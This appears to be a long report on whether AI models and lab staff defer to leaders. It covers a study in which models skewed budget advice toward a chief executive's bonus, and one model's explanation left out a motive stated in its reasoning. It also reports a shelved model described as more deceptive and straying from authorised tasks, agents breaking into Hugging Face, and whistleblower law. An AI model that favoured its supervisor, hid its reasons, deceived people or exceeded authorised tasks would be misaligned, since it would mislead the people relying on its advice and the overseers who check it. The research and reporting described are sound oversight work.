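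In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), Eric So of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind tested whether a reporting relationship alone is enough to bias an AI model. They asked eight models to recommend how much an invented company, Nexara, should spend on a project. Each model first read that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income, the profit from ordinary business, reached $9.8 million.

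In half of the trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in the other half to miss it by $30,000. When the company was going to miss, cutting a research programme or a marketing campaign would have saved the bonus. Cutting an equipment purchase would not, because of how accountants treat them, so the equipment trials served as a control. The model learned from two sentences in its instructions whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm. All the models also had instructions to be objective and consider long-term value.

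A company about to miss a target may have honest reasons to save money. To account for this, So and Imas measured how much more the models recommended cutting when the bonus was at risk, and compared that increase across the three reporting lines. In a follow-up, they told the models how much future value the company would lose by cutting research. The table gives the increase in the recommended cut, in percentage points of the budget.

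| Model reports to | Main study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | +8.1 | +0.9 |
| Board | +3.5 | Not tested |
| Outside auditor | +4.3 | −6.9 |
| Gap between chief executive and auditor | 3.8 | 7.8 |

When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive cut about $6,000 more from a $75,000 budget, and models that reported to the auditor cut about $3,200 more. The equipment trials showed no effect under any reporting line, so the models were responding to whether a cut would secure the bonus.

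The gap of 3.8 points is less certain than the separate increases. If reporting lines made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 6.5% of the time, or in either direction about 13% of the time. Five models showed a clear response to the chief executive's bonus, but OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

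Most of the larger gap in the follow-up comes from the models that reported to the auditor, so it is not stronger evidence of loyalty. When the chief executive's bonus was at risk, these models recommended smaller cuts, which accounts for 6.9 of the 7.8 points. Models that reported to the chief executive barely changed their advice. A model told to work for an auditor may have treated the bonus as a reason for suspicion. If so, the gap reflects independence in the auditor's models more than loyalty in the chief executive's.

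So and Imas also excluded one model, DeepSeek R1, from the main follow-up analysis after seeing that its results went strongly in the opposite direction. Including it shrinks the gap to 4.2 points.

A different experiment gives better evidence of loyalty. All the models reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The increase in cuts was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the chief executive and 4.2 points when it went to the other executive, and all four models tested showed a larger increase for the chief executive. In a third version, where the target was the company's public earnings forecast and nobody's bonus depended on it, the increase was 13.6 points. Although So and Imas consider this version less comparable, it suggests that models can pursue a company target as strongly as their supervisor's bonus.

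Some of the models' written reasoning resembles what a compliant employee might do. In one trial, a model wrote in its reasoning that stopping the research programme would secure the bonus, but that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. Its explanation to the chief executive recommended stopping the programme because of the project's risks and didn't mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that the explanation was shorter than the reasoning and may simply have left things out, so the example doesn't prove that the model meant to hide anything.

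They also tried to remove the bias by adding a sentence to the instructions. Asking the model to imagine an outside review or to consider everyone affected did not help. A general request to disclose conflicts of interest may have helped a little, but the result was too uncertain to tell. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation reduced the increase in cuts from 9.7 points to 1.9.

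A lab could copy that remedy when it knows what the conflict is, for example by telling a reviewing agent to ignore an executive's promised launch date. It would be harder to list every ambition and grudge that an agent might pick up from months of company messages.

So and Imas tested agents on marketing budgets, not on whether they would play down a safety problem. The study also had no human advisers for comparison, and people given the same bonus memo might have shown a larger bias. The eight models were small or already dated when the paper appeared, and are much weaker than those leading labs now use. Newer models could be less biased, or they could be better at finding respectable reasons for what their supervisor wants.

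If a lab replaces ten human reviewers with ten copies of one AI model, the copies may share nearly all their blind spots. That would be close to the extreme case in the reviewer calculation, where ten reviewers do little better than two independent ones. A bias towards the supervisor would also appear in every copy. Using models from several developers would help, unless similar training had taught them the same habits.

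One advantage of AI reviewers is that a lab can test them repeatedly without their remembering, whereas a human tester would recognise a report the second time she saw it. The lab can give a model the same report of a failed test thousands of times, changing only whether it is writing for the head of the product, the safety committee or an outside evaluator. If the model calls the failure serious for one reader and minor for another, the lab has measured the bias directly.

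## What happened when AI lab staff objected

Fear silences some people at AI labs, but others object anyway, and their leaders have reacted in very different ways. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model after its own safety tests and, within days, dismissed three safety researchers. Four factors might explain such differences: staffing (a leader's need to keep people or preference for loyal ones), competition with rival labs, secrecy, and legal authority (someone other than the leader having the power to decide). Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI.

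### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike led. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and were among the first known staff changes since Altman regained his board seat in March. The Decoder described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier.

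Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about protecting OpenAI's research secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he sent it to the board. According to thezvi's summary of Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*, human resources officially warned him for this and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

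Before dismissing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety, what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman, and the superalignment team's "loyalty" to the company. This is the closest known case to a loyalty test at an AI lab, although Aschenbrenner is the only source for it. A question about loyalty to a company isn't necessarily about loyalty to its chief executive. But most of OpenAI's staff had recently sided with Altman against the board, so an employee asked about both his attempted removal and loyalty to the company in one interview might struggle to tell the two loyalties apart.

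The two sides also disagree about the leak. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about safety and security, after checking it for sensitive material. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time, and that the company had told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times the next month that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company had told its board about the security incident before he joined.

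Secrecy could justify dismissing someone who sent confidential plans to outsiders, but it can't easily justify the earlier warning, because the directors were entitled to know about the company's security. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI punished an employee for informing the body that supervises its chief executive. The insecure ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model would want to do the same. A written record of what the company told him at each stage would show how much the memo contributed to his dismissal. Much less is public about Izmailov, whose account might be very different from Aschenbrenner's.

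### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which the letter *Pacing the Frontier* borrowed.

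Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. A design that hid the reasoning would prevent this. Korbak had been investigating why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was trying to arrange commitments between companies to keep the problem from getting worse. Such commitments could have limited how OpenAI built its future products.

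The three say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. The table combines their letter with the posts quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and by Forlini.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
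| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details from documents, and kept his managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

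Korbak said OpenAI told him this orally, without specifying what he had said to METR or when. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

OpenAI has described its findings only in general terms. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted the company as saying a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had disclosed. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied that the firings were about "raising safety concerns or speaking out" and said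 it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns.

These accounts are partly compatible. If Korbak sent METR something he should have kept to himself, OpenAI could truthfully say that it did not dismiss him for raising concerns, and he could truthfully say that it dismissed him for talking to METR. The two sides disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

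Wang's case should be the easiest to check because OpenAI's systems should contain her request to the IT department, the time she opened the email and the time she told the executive about it. If the records match her account, dismissing her for that email would look harsh, though OpenAI may have had other grounds it never mentioned to her. Checking Korbak's and Balesni's accounts would require seeing their messages to outsiders and any permission their managers gave. METR declined to discuss the dismissals with NPR.

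The investigation is also in dispute. The researchers had heard a rumour that OpenAI suspected them over a shared memo at board level. They wrote that nobody had raised this with them, so they could not correct what they believed was a mistake. An investigator who doesn't raise a suspicion with the people involved can easily reach the wrong conclusion, even with no wish to punish anyone. If the rumour was false, however, OpenAI had no suspicion to raise with them.

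Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. But worrying about AI was plainly acceptable at the company. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which the company supported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly said he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor, which was also Balesni's aim. A narrower version of Balesni's claim is more plausible, namely that the company objected to staff pursuing those worries with outsiders it did not control.

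Testing even the narrower claim would require knowing how OpenAI treated people who did similar things for other reasons. If the company had only warned a salesperson who opened the wrong email, or an engineer who told a supplier too much, Wang's dismissal would suggest that her safety work counted against her. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, but a court or an outside investigator could ask for them.

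### The effect on colleagues

The three wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. Wang described the message to staff as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". They may well have heard about this fear from friends at the company, but they were also defending their reputations. No published survey of OpenAI's staff has measured the effect.

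A chilling effect could occur even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Suppose a researcher there had put the chance that the company punishes people for safety work at 10%. She thinks that dismissals like these, with no published details, are five times as likely at a company that does so as at one that doesn't. Her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%.

She has good reason to be more careful, although she still thinks OpenAI is probably innocent. The company could reassure her by publishing enough detail, with private material removed, to make an innocent explanation more likely. Clear rules on outside contacts would also help.

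An unnamed OpenAI research leader responded to the letter in a memo to staff on 7 October, the day before the three researchers published it, saying the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Two days later OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and would soon announce details. It also praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas. Agreeing with people after dismissing them is easy, so the terms of those contracts matter more than the praise. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to give METR less access.

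EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported the same two positions on the reasons for the dismissals on 23 October. On the available evidence, secrecy explains the dismissals best, since both sides describe a dispute over information. There is less evidence that loyalty to Altman was a factor. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety delivered the news, and the published accounts don't establish what part Altman played.

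The case still resembles Aschenbrenner's. Both times, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, and some of them replied that they had been consulting outside experts in the usual way. OpenAI and some of its safety staff apparently still disagreed about what the usual way was two and a half years later.

### The donation that OpenAI's president dropped

Staff had more success against Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The group expected another $25 million from the couple in early 2026. Employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, although Brockman said he gave the money in a personal capacity.

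*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces the dispute through internal Slack messages. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post. OpenAI's published post on the super PAC said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused and had no plans to give more "at this time", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

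Brockman's explanation supports the view that staff can restrain leaders, because he mentioned the effect on people at the company. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory. The timing fits this view less well, because the second donation was due by the end of March, two months before Kwon showed staff the post, and it had not arrived. Either the criticism was already having an effect by then, or Brockman had begun to lose interest for his own reasons. In May he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

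Brockman also had reason to want good relations with staff that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that several top executives had left within a month and that he was building a new leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Recruiting is easier when a president isn't quarrelling with his employees. Building the team also gave him more say over who would lead the company, and a president who gives way on a donation might still choose executives less inclined to challenge him.

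The concession cost OpenAI nothing, since the money was Brockman's. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance. That is under 1% of what Brockman had decided not to give, so their complaints affected political funding far more than their own donations could.

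### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a safety problem changing a product. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that it had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

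In this case, the warning from testing seems to have led OpenAI to change its plan. Competition should have pushed it towards release, because its rivals were selling strong models. The decision therefore counts against the idea that competing labs always release whatever they have.

It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders will listen to an objection they dislike. Nobody has reported that anyone wanted to release the model despite the results. If the testers, the sales staff and Altman all agreed that it wasn't ready, objecting took no courage. The faults were also bad for business, since a company that uses an AI agent to run its accounts does not want one that lies or strays from its task. Safety and profit would have conflicted more sharply over a model that customers loved but that could help someone build a weapon.

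The delay was also short. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as thezvi noted in *AI #195*. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Minutes of the meeting where the company decided would show who argued for what, and whether the board's safety committee, which could have stopped the release on its own, took part.

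### David Robinson's essay and disputes over research

Less than a week after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson, a safety worker leaving OpenAI after three and a half years, argued that the company's problems went well beyond any one model. According to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that OpenAI's culture was "broken" and that no major AI company was careful enough. He thought repeated failures of safety controls were common across the industry, and wanted labs to meet standards like those for nuclear power and aviation.

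A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. The company had paused training on its most advanced models until it added more safeguards. The shelved release partly supports Pusateri's claim, but it doesn't address Robinson's point, because a lab can be strict about what it sells and still be careless about what it runs internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so careful release decisions would not have prevented the break-in.

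Robinson's complaint is hard to settle because it concerns a pattern. Listing every failure of a safety control at OpenAI over two years would help test it by showing how often the same kind of failure recurred. If engineers fixed the cause each time, the culture would look healthier than Robinson says. His explanation applies to the whole industry, which points more to competition than to Altman's choice of staff. No change at OpenAI can yet be traced to the essay.

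Other former employees have objected to what OpenAI allows its researchers to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

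Tom Cunningham made a similar complaint about economic research. In a farewell message to colleagues, reported by Wired and quoted by Windows Central, he wrote that his team was turning into a "de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Kwon rejected the criticism in an internal memo. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to hold back research about lost jobs, so secrecy and competition overlap here. Kwon does not always dismiss staff complaints, since he helped to distance the company from Leading the Future after employees objected to it.

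### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The evidence from other labs is much thinner. Anthropic's best-known objector, Jacob Coxon, had the most effect after he resigned. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill. The New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). It isn't clear whether he had first asked Anthropic to change a particular decision, so his case is much better evidence about the effects of going public than about how Anthropic handles an objection from someone who stays.

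Time reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, had signed an internal letter that May. They asked the company to stop supplying its technology to military organisations and to create a body that would prevent such use in future. Several employees told Time that they had received no meaningful response, while Google said its work complied with its AI principles. In February 2025, Google removed from those principles its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The signatories had good jobs and plenty of other options, but 5% of a workforce may be too few to put pressure on a company. Their dispute was also about who should use the technology, not about a failed test.

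The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that employees in several Meta departments had warned that the company's companion chatbots could engage in sexual role-play, including with children. After the newspaper shared its own test results, Meta changed the bots and blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured and denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. If the staff's warnings came first, as the report suggests, publicity led to changes that internal objections had not.

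No objection by xAI staff is well documented. CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had told a meeting he was unhappy about restrictions on the image generator of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Three members of a small safety team announced their departures at about the same time, without giving reasons. They may have argued with Musk or found better jobs. Later that month, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people and investigations by several regulators, the company restricted the tool. The most likely explanation for that change is legal pressure from governments rather than pressure from staff.

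### What moved leaders and what did not

The table compares known cases in which staff objected to a lab's plans or practices, or test results cast doubt on them. The last column gives the best-supported explanation for each case, though the evidence is sometimes weak.

| Case | Route | Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Memo to the board | Warning, then dismissal over an alleged leak | Secrecy, perhaps with loyalty |
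| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Work with outside experts, then a letter | Dismissal first; OpenAI later endorsed their recommendations | Secrecy |
| Brockman's donation, OpenAI | Open criticism by staff | No second donation | Staffing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI | Internal tests | No release | Test results that also mattered to customers |
| Military contracts, Google DeepMind | Internal letter | No meaningful response by August 2024, according to staff | Competition for contracts |
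| Companion chatbots, Meta | Internal warnings | Changes after press inquiries | Competition, then publicity |

Leaders gave way when they had little to lose or when a test had found a fault that customers would notice. This fits Prendergast's argument that staff are freer to disagree when others can check their work, as they can with a failed test but not with an opinion about a military contract.

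Two of the cases went badly for people who had bypassed their managers and given information to the board or to outside experts. A tester would need those same routes if her managers stopped listening. OpenAI may have had good reasons each time, but a cautious employee might still conclude that complaining on Slack about a donation is safer than showing a worrying document to an evaluator.

None of these cases shows that hiring for loyalty to a leader caused a lab to miss a danger. The closest evidence is the question about loyalty in Aschenbrenner's interview, but OpenAI had already hired him. Such hiring would mostly do its harm earlier, by filling a lab with people who never object and so don't appear in cases like these.

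### Why the known cases mislead

Outsiders hear about only a few objections, and those few are unrepresentative. When a tester finds a fault and her manager fixes it that afternoon, she has little reason to call a journalist. Suppose that staff at a lab raise 100 objections in a year and leaders handle 80 of them well. If 2% of those 80 become public, along with 30% of the 20 handled badly, the public will hear of about 1.6 successes and 6 failures. Judging by the public cases, the lab would seem to mishandle 79% of objections when it actually mishandled 20%.

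Other distortions make labs look better than they are. Companies are more willing to announce that they held back a model for safety reasons than that they ignored a warning. Some people who could describe a failure are not free to do so. Platformer noted, for example, that the staff who complained about confidentiality agreements in June 2024 gave few details. Objections that people never dared to raise are also missing from the record.

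Staff who do speak have usually left, often unhappily, and they choose what to tell. Their former employers may be unable to respond fully without revealing secrets or private information about staff. Leakers also have motives, and whoever leaked the Slack messages about Brockman's donation presumably wanted people to read them. If an executive changed his mind in a dull conversation, there may have been no reason to leak it.

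These biases make it risky to rank the labs. OpenAI's many public disputes may mean it treats objectors worse than its rivals do, or that its staff argue more openly and talk to more reporters. A lab whose employees were too frightened or too contented to complain would produce no stories, and either could explain xAI's short record.

A fairer sample would start from decisions rather than disputes. An investigator with access to several labs could pick 20 releases at random from each and ask the testers, separately and in confidence, what worried them at the time. She could then compare their answers with what reached the person who approved the release. She would find objections that led to a quiet fix, objections that managers blocked, and concerns that nobody mentioned until she asked.

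## Whether protected channels can replace independent-minded staff

Even if most managers at a lab defer to its chief executive, one worried employee could still stop a dangerous release if she had a channel that bypassed them. That channel must reach someone the chief executive did not appoint, or the objection will go to another loyal subordinate. It must protect the person who uses it. It must also require a response, because otherwise an ally of the chief executive can simply ignore the report. Finally, it must reach someone who can delay a release, since a sympathetic listener without that power can do little in the final week before it.

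### A danger that breaks no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken a law. California partly closed this gap with SB 53, an AI safety law signed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

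Suppose a tester at a Californian lab finds, a week before release, that a chatbot sometimes persuades severely depressed users to stop taking their medication. She thinks the chatbot could kill 200 people in a year. No law forbids selling it, and her managers, who owe their jobs to the chief executive, tell her to drop the matter.

SB 53 would probably not protect her if she took this to the state. It protects reports of a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The chatbot does none of these, and its victims would die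 in separate incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the single-incident rule for this reason and notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

If the model instead helped people make biological weapons, the law would protect the tester if she was a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could cover a few members of a safety team or a large share of the staff, and that courts may have to decide which. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. The law also leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models. Early drafts included them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

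Some employees can get around these limits. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and any employee may report a violation of the law. If the lab's framework ruled out releasing a chatbot that endangers depressed users, the release would be a violation and the tester could report it safely. Detailed promises therefore give staff more protection, which gives a lab that wants fewer complaints a reason to keep its promises vague.

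SB 53 gives the employees it does protect real help in court. Under the section reproduced by FindLaw, an employee has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the lab's conduct is frightening her colleagues. But the state's own penalty is weak. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation for companies with revenue above $500 million, which is less than 0.002% of their annual revenue.

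The burden of proof matters because the two sides usually disagree about motive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A court could examine both accounts closely. But SB 53's special rules would apply only if she had reported a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and a product that is bad for children may be neither.

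SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Whoever uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation. The lab's officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. The channel gets a report past loyal managers and produces an answer, but slowly. If a lab shared reports with its directors only once a quarter, a report would have about an 8% chance (7 days out of 91) of reaching them within a week.

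Apart from the directors, nobody who receives a report under SB 53 has clear power to stop a release. According to LawAI, California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change what it does. The law was also too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in its first year (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it the month after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

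### What Congress and the European Union offer

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do more for the tester with the chatbot. She could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. She could take her report to a regulator, the attorney general, a member of Congress, her supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act. If the lab punished her, she could win her job back, twice her lost pay, and damages. She could not sign these rights away in a contract.

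The bill lets her report a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, but not the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that she would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the lab's response was inadequate. A manager who had called another meeting about the chatbot could say that he had responded. The bill requires only that she reasonably believe her report, which should make her case easier to establish, but she would have to guess how a court would read a phrase that no earlier federal whistleblower law contains.

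Twice the lost pay could also leave her much worse off. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and loses unvested shares worth $2 million when the lab dismisses her. After a year without work, she would receive $600,000 in back pay. If the court awarded nothing for the shares, she would still be $1.7 million worse off. Gitau and colleagues say the law on unvested equity is unsettled, and they want the bill to mention such equity explicitly. They also want the bill to protect employees' visas, because a foreign researcher who is dismissed can lose the right to stay in the country.

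The table applies the two American measures to other people who might report a problem.

| Who reports what | SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor finds that a model helps with biological weapons | Probably not protected | Protected if the lab failed to respond appropriately |
| An outside evaluator's employee finds the same thing | Not protected | Probably not protected, since the lab doesn't pay her |
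| An engineer warns that spies could steal a new model | Unclear | Protected |
| An employee reports that the lab broke its own safety framework | Protected | Protected only if this also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed |
| An employee warns the public directly | No explicit protection | No explicit protection |

The bill has moved slowly. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since the bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups later sent the committee's chairman a letter of support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The House has been no quicker with AI bills in general.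 Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* reports that none of the 11 that cleared committee there over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

The European Commission already runs a channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, that lets people professionally connected to an AI developer report violations of the EU's AI Act anonymously, then follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can all use it, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). Legal protection began after the tool's launch, on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that anyone who used the tool before then risked retaliation.

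The European tool accepts only reports of violations, but more things count as violations under the AI Act than under American law. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks to public health and safety, so a lab that ignored the tester's finding might break European law without breaking any American law. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. No American measure described here connects a report to an authority with that power. But an order would apply only in Europe and would almost certainly come long after the release. A tester in San Francisco could also struggle to enforce European protections against an American employer.

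### Contracts that forbid criticism

The right to report a danger is less useful to someone who has promised never to criticise the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the news site Vox published the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard paperwork and released former staff from their promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

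It took a journalist and an employee willing to give up a fortune to expose a contract that OpenAI's internal processes had left in place. SB 53 now bars AI developers from using contracts to block the reports it protects, but it doesn't stop them from restricting what employees tell the public. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to forbid any agreement that discourages a protected report, copying a rule that already covers reports to the US financial regulator. That would help employees who don't know which parts of their contracts a court would enforce.

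Google DeepMind staff in London raised the same problem in November 2026. Many had signed a broad non-disparagement agreement as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which drew on Washington Post reporting. Dozens joined a discussion group about it, and some compared the agreement to Orwell's *1984*. It is unclear whether Google would enforce the agreement, but one employee said even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people".

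British law gives these employees more protection than many of them may realise. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It also voids any contract term that would prevent such a report. A London tester who found the dangerous chatbot could tell her employer or an appropriate regulator with firmer protection than a colleague in California. Telling a newspaper is much riskier because the law sets stricter conditions. An unenforceable clause can still keep staff quiet, since most will not take legal advice before deciding whether to speak.

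### Hotlines and boards

Labs had begun setting up their own channels before the law required them. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, after the inquiry into Altman's removal. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer responsible for the policy. In the same document, the company promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

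A lab's own channel is only as independent as whoever reads the reports. LawAI noted that SB 53 doesn't say what makes an internal process "reasonable", so a lab could have its own lawyers read the reports, or even an executive whom the reports might concern. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an employee who reports anonymously, which can be easy. If 12 people know about a failed test and 9 of them have said in meetings that they are happy with the model, a report about the test almost certainly came from one of the other 3.

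A board committee can be more independent and have real power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, and the chief executive no longer sits on it. But its members are not in the building every day, and they depend on executives for much of what they know. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him an official warning for sending a security memo to the board. A committee could make itself easier to reach by naming one member any tester can call, promising a written reply within two days, and holding the release until it has replied. The hold would need a limit, or one stubborn employee could block every product.

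### Outside evaluators with an employee's access

An outside evaluator doesn't have to wait for an employee to report a problem. On 12 September 2026 Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Korbak, Wang and Balesni later described this as a public commitment, but calling an idea great is not a promise to carry it out. Two weeks after Altman's statement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to partner with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding" (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*), which leaves nobody to enforce them.

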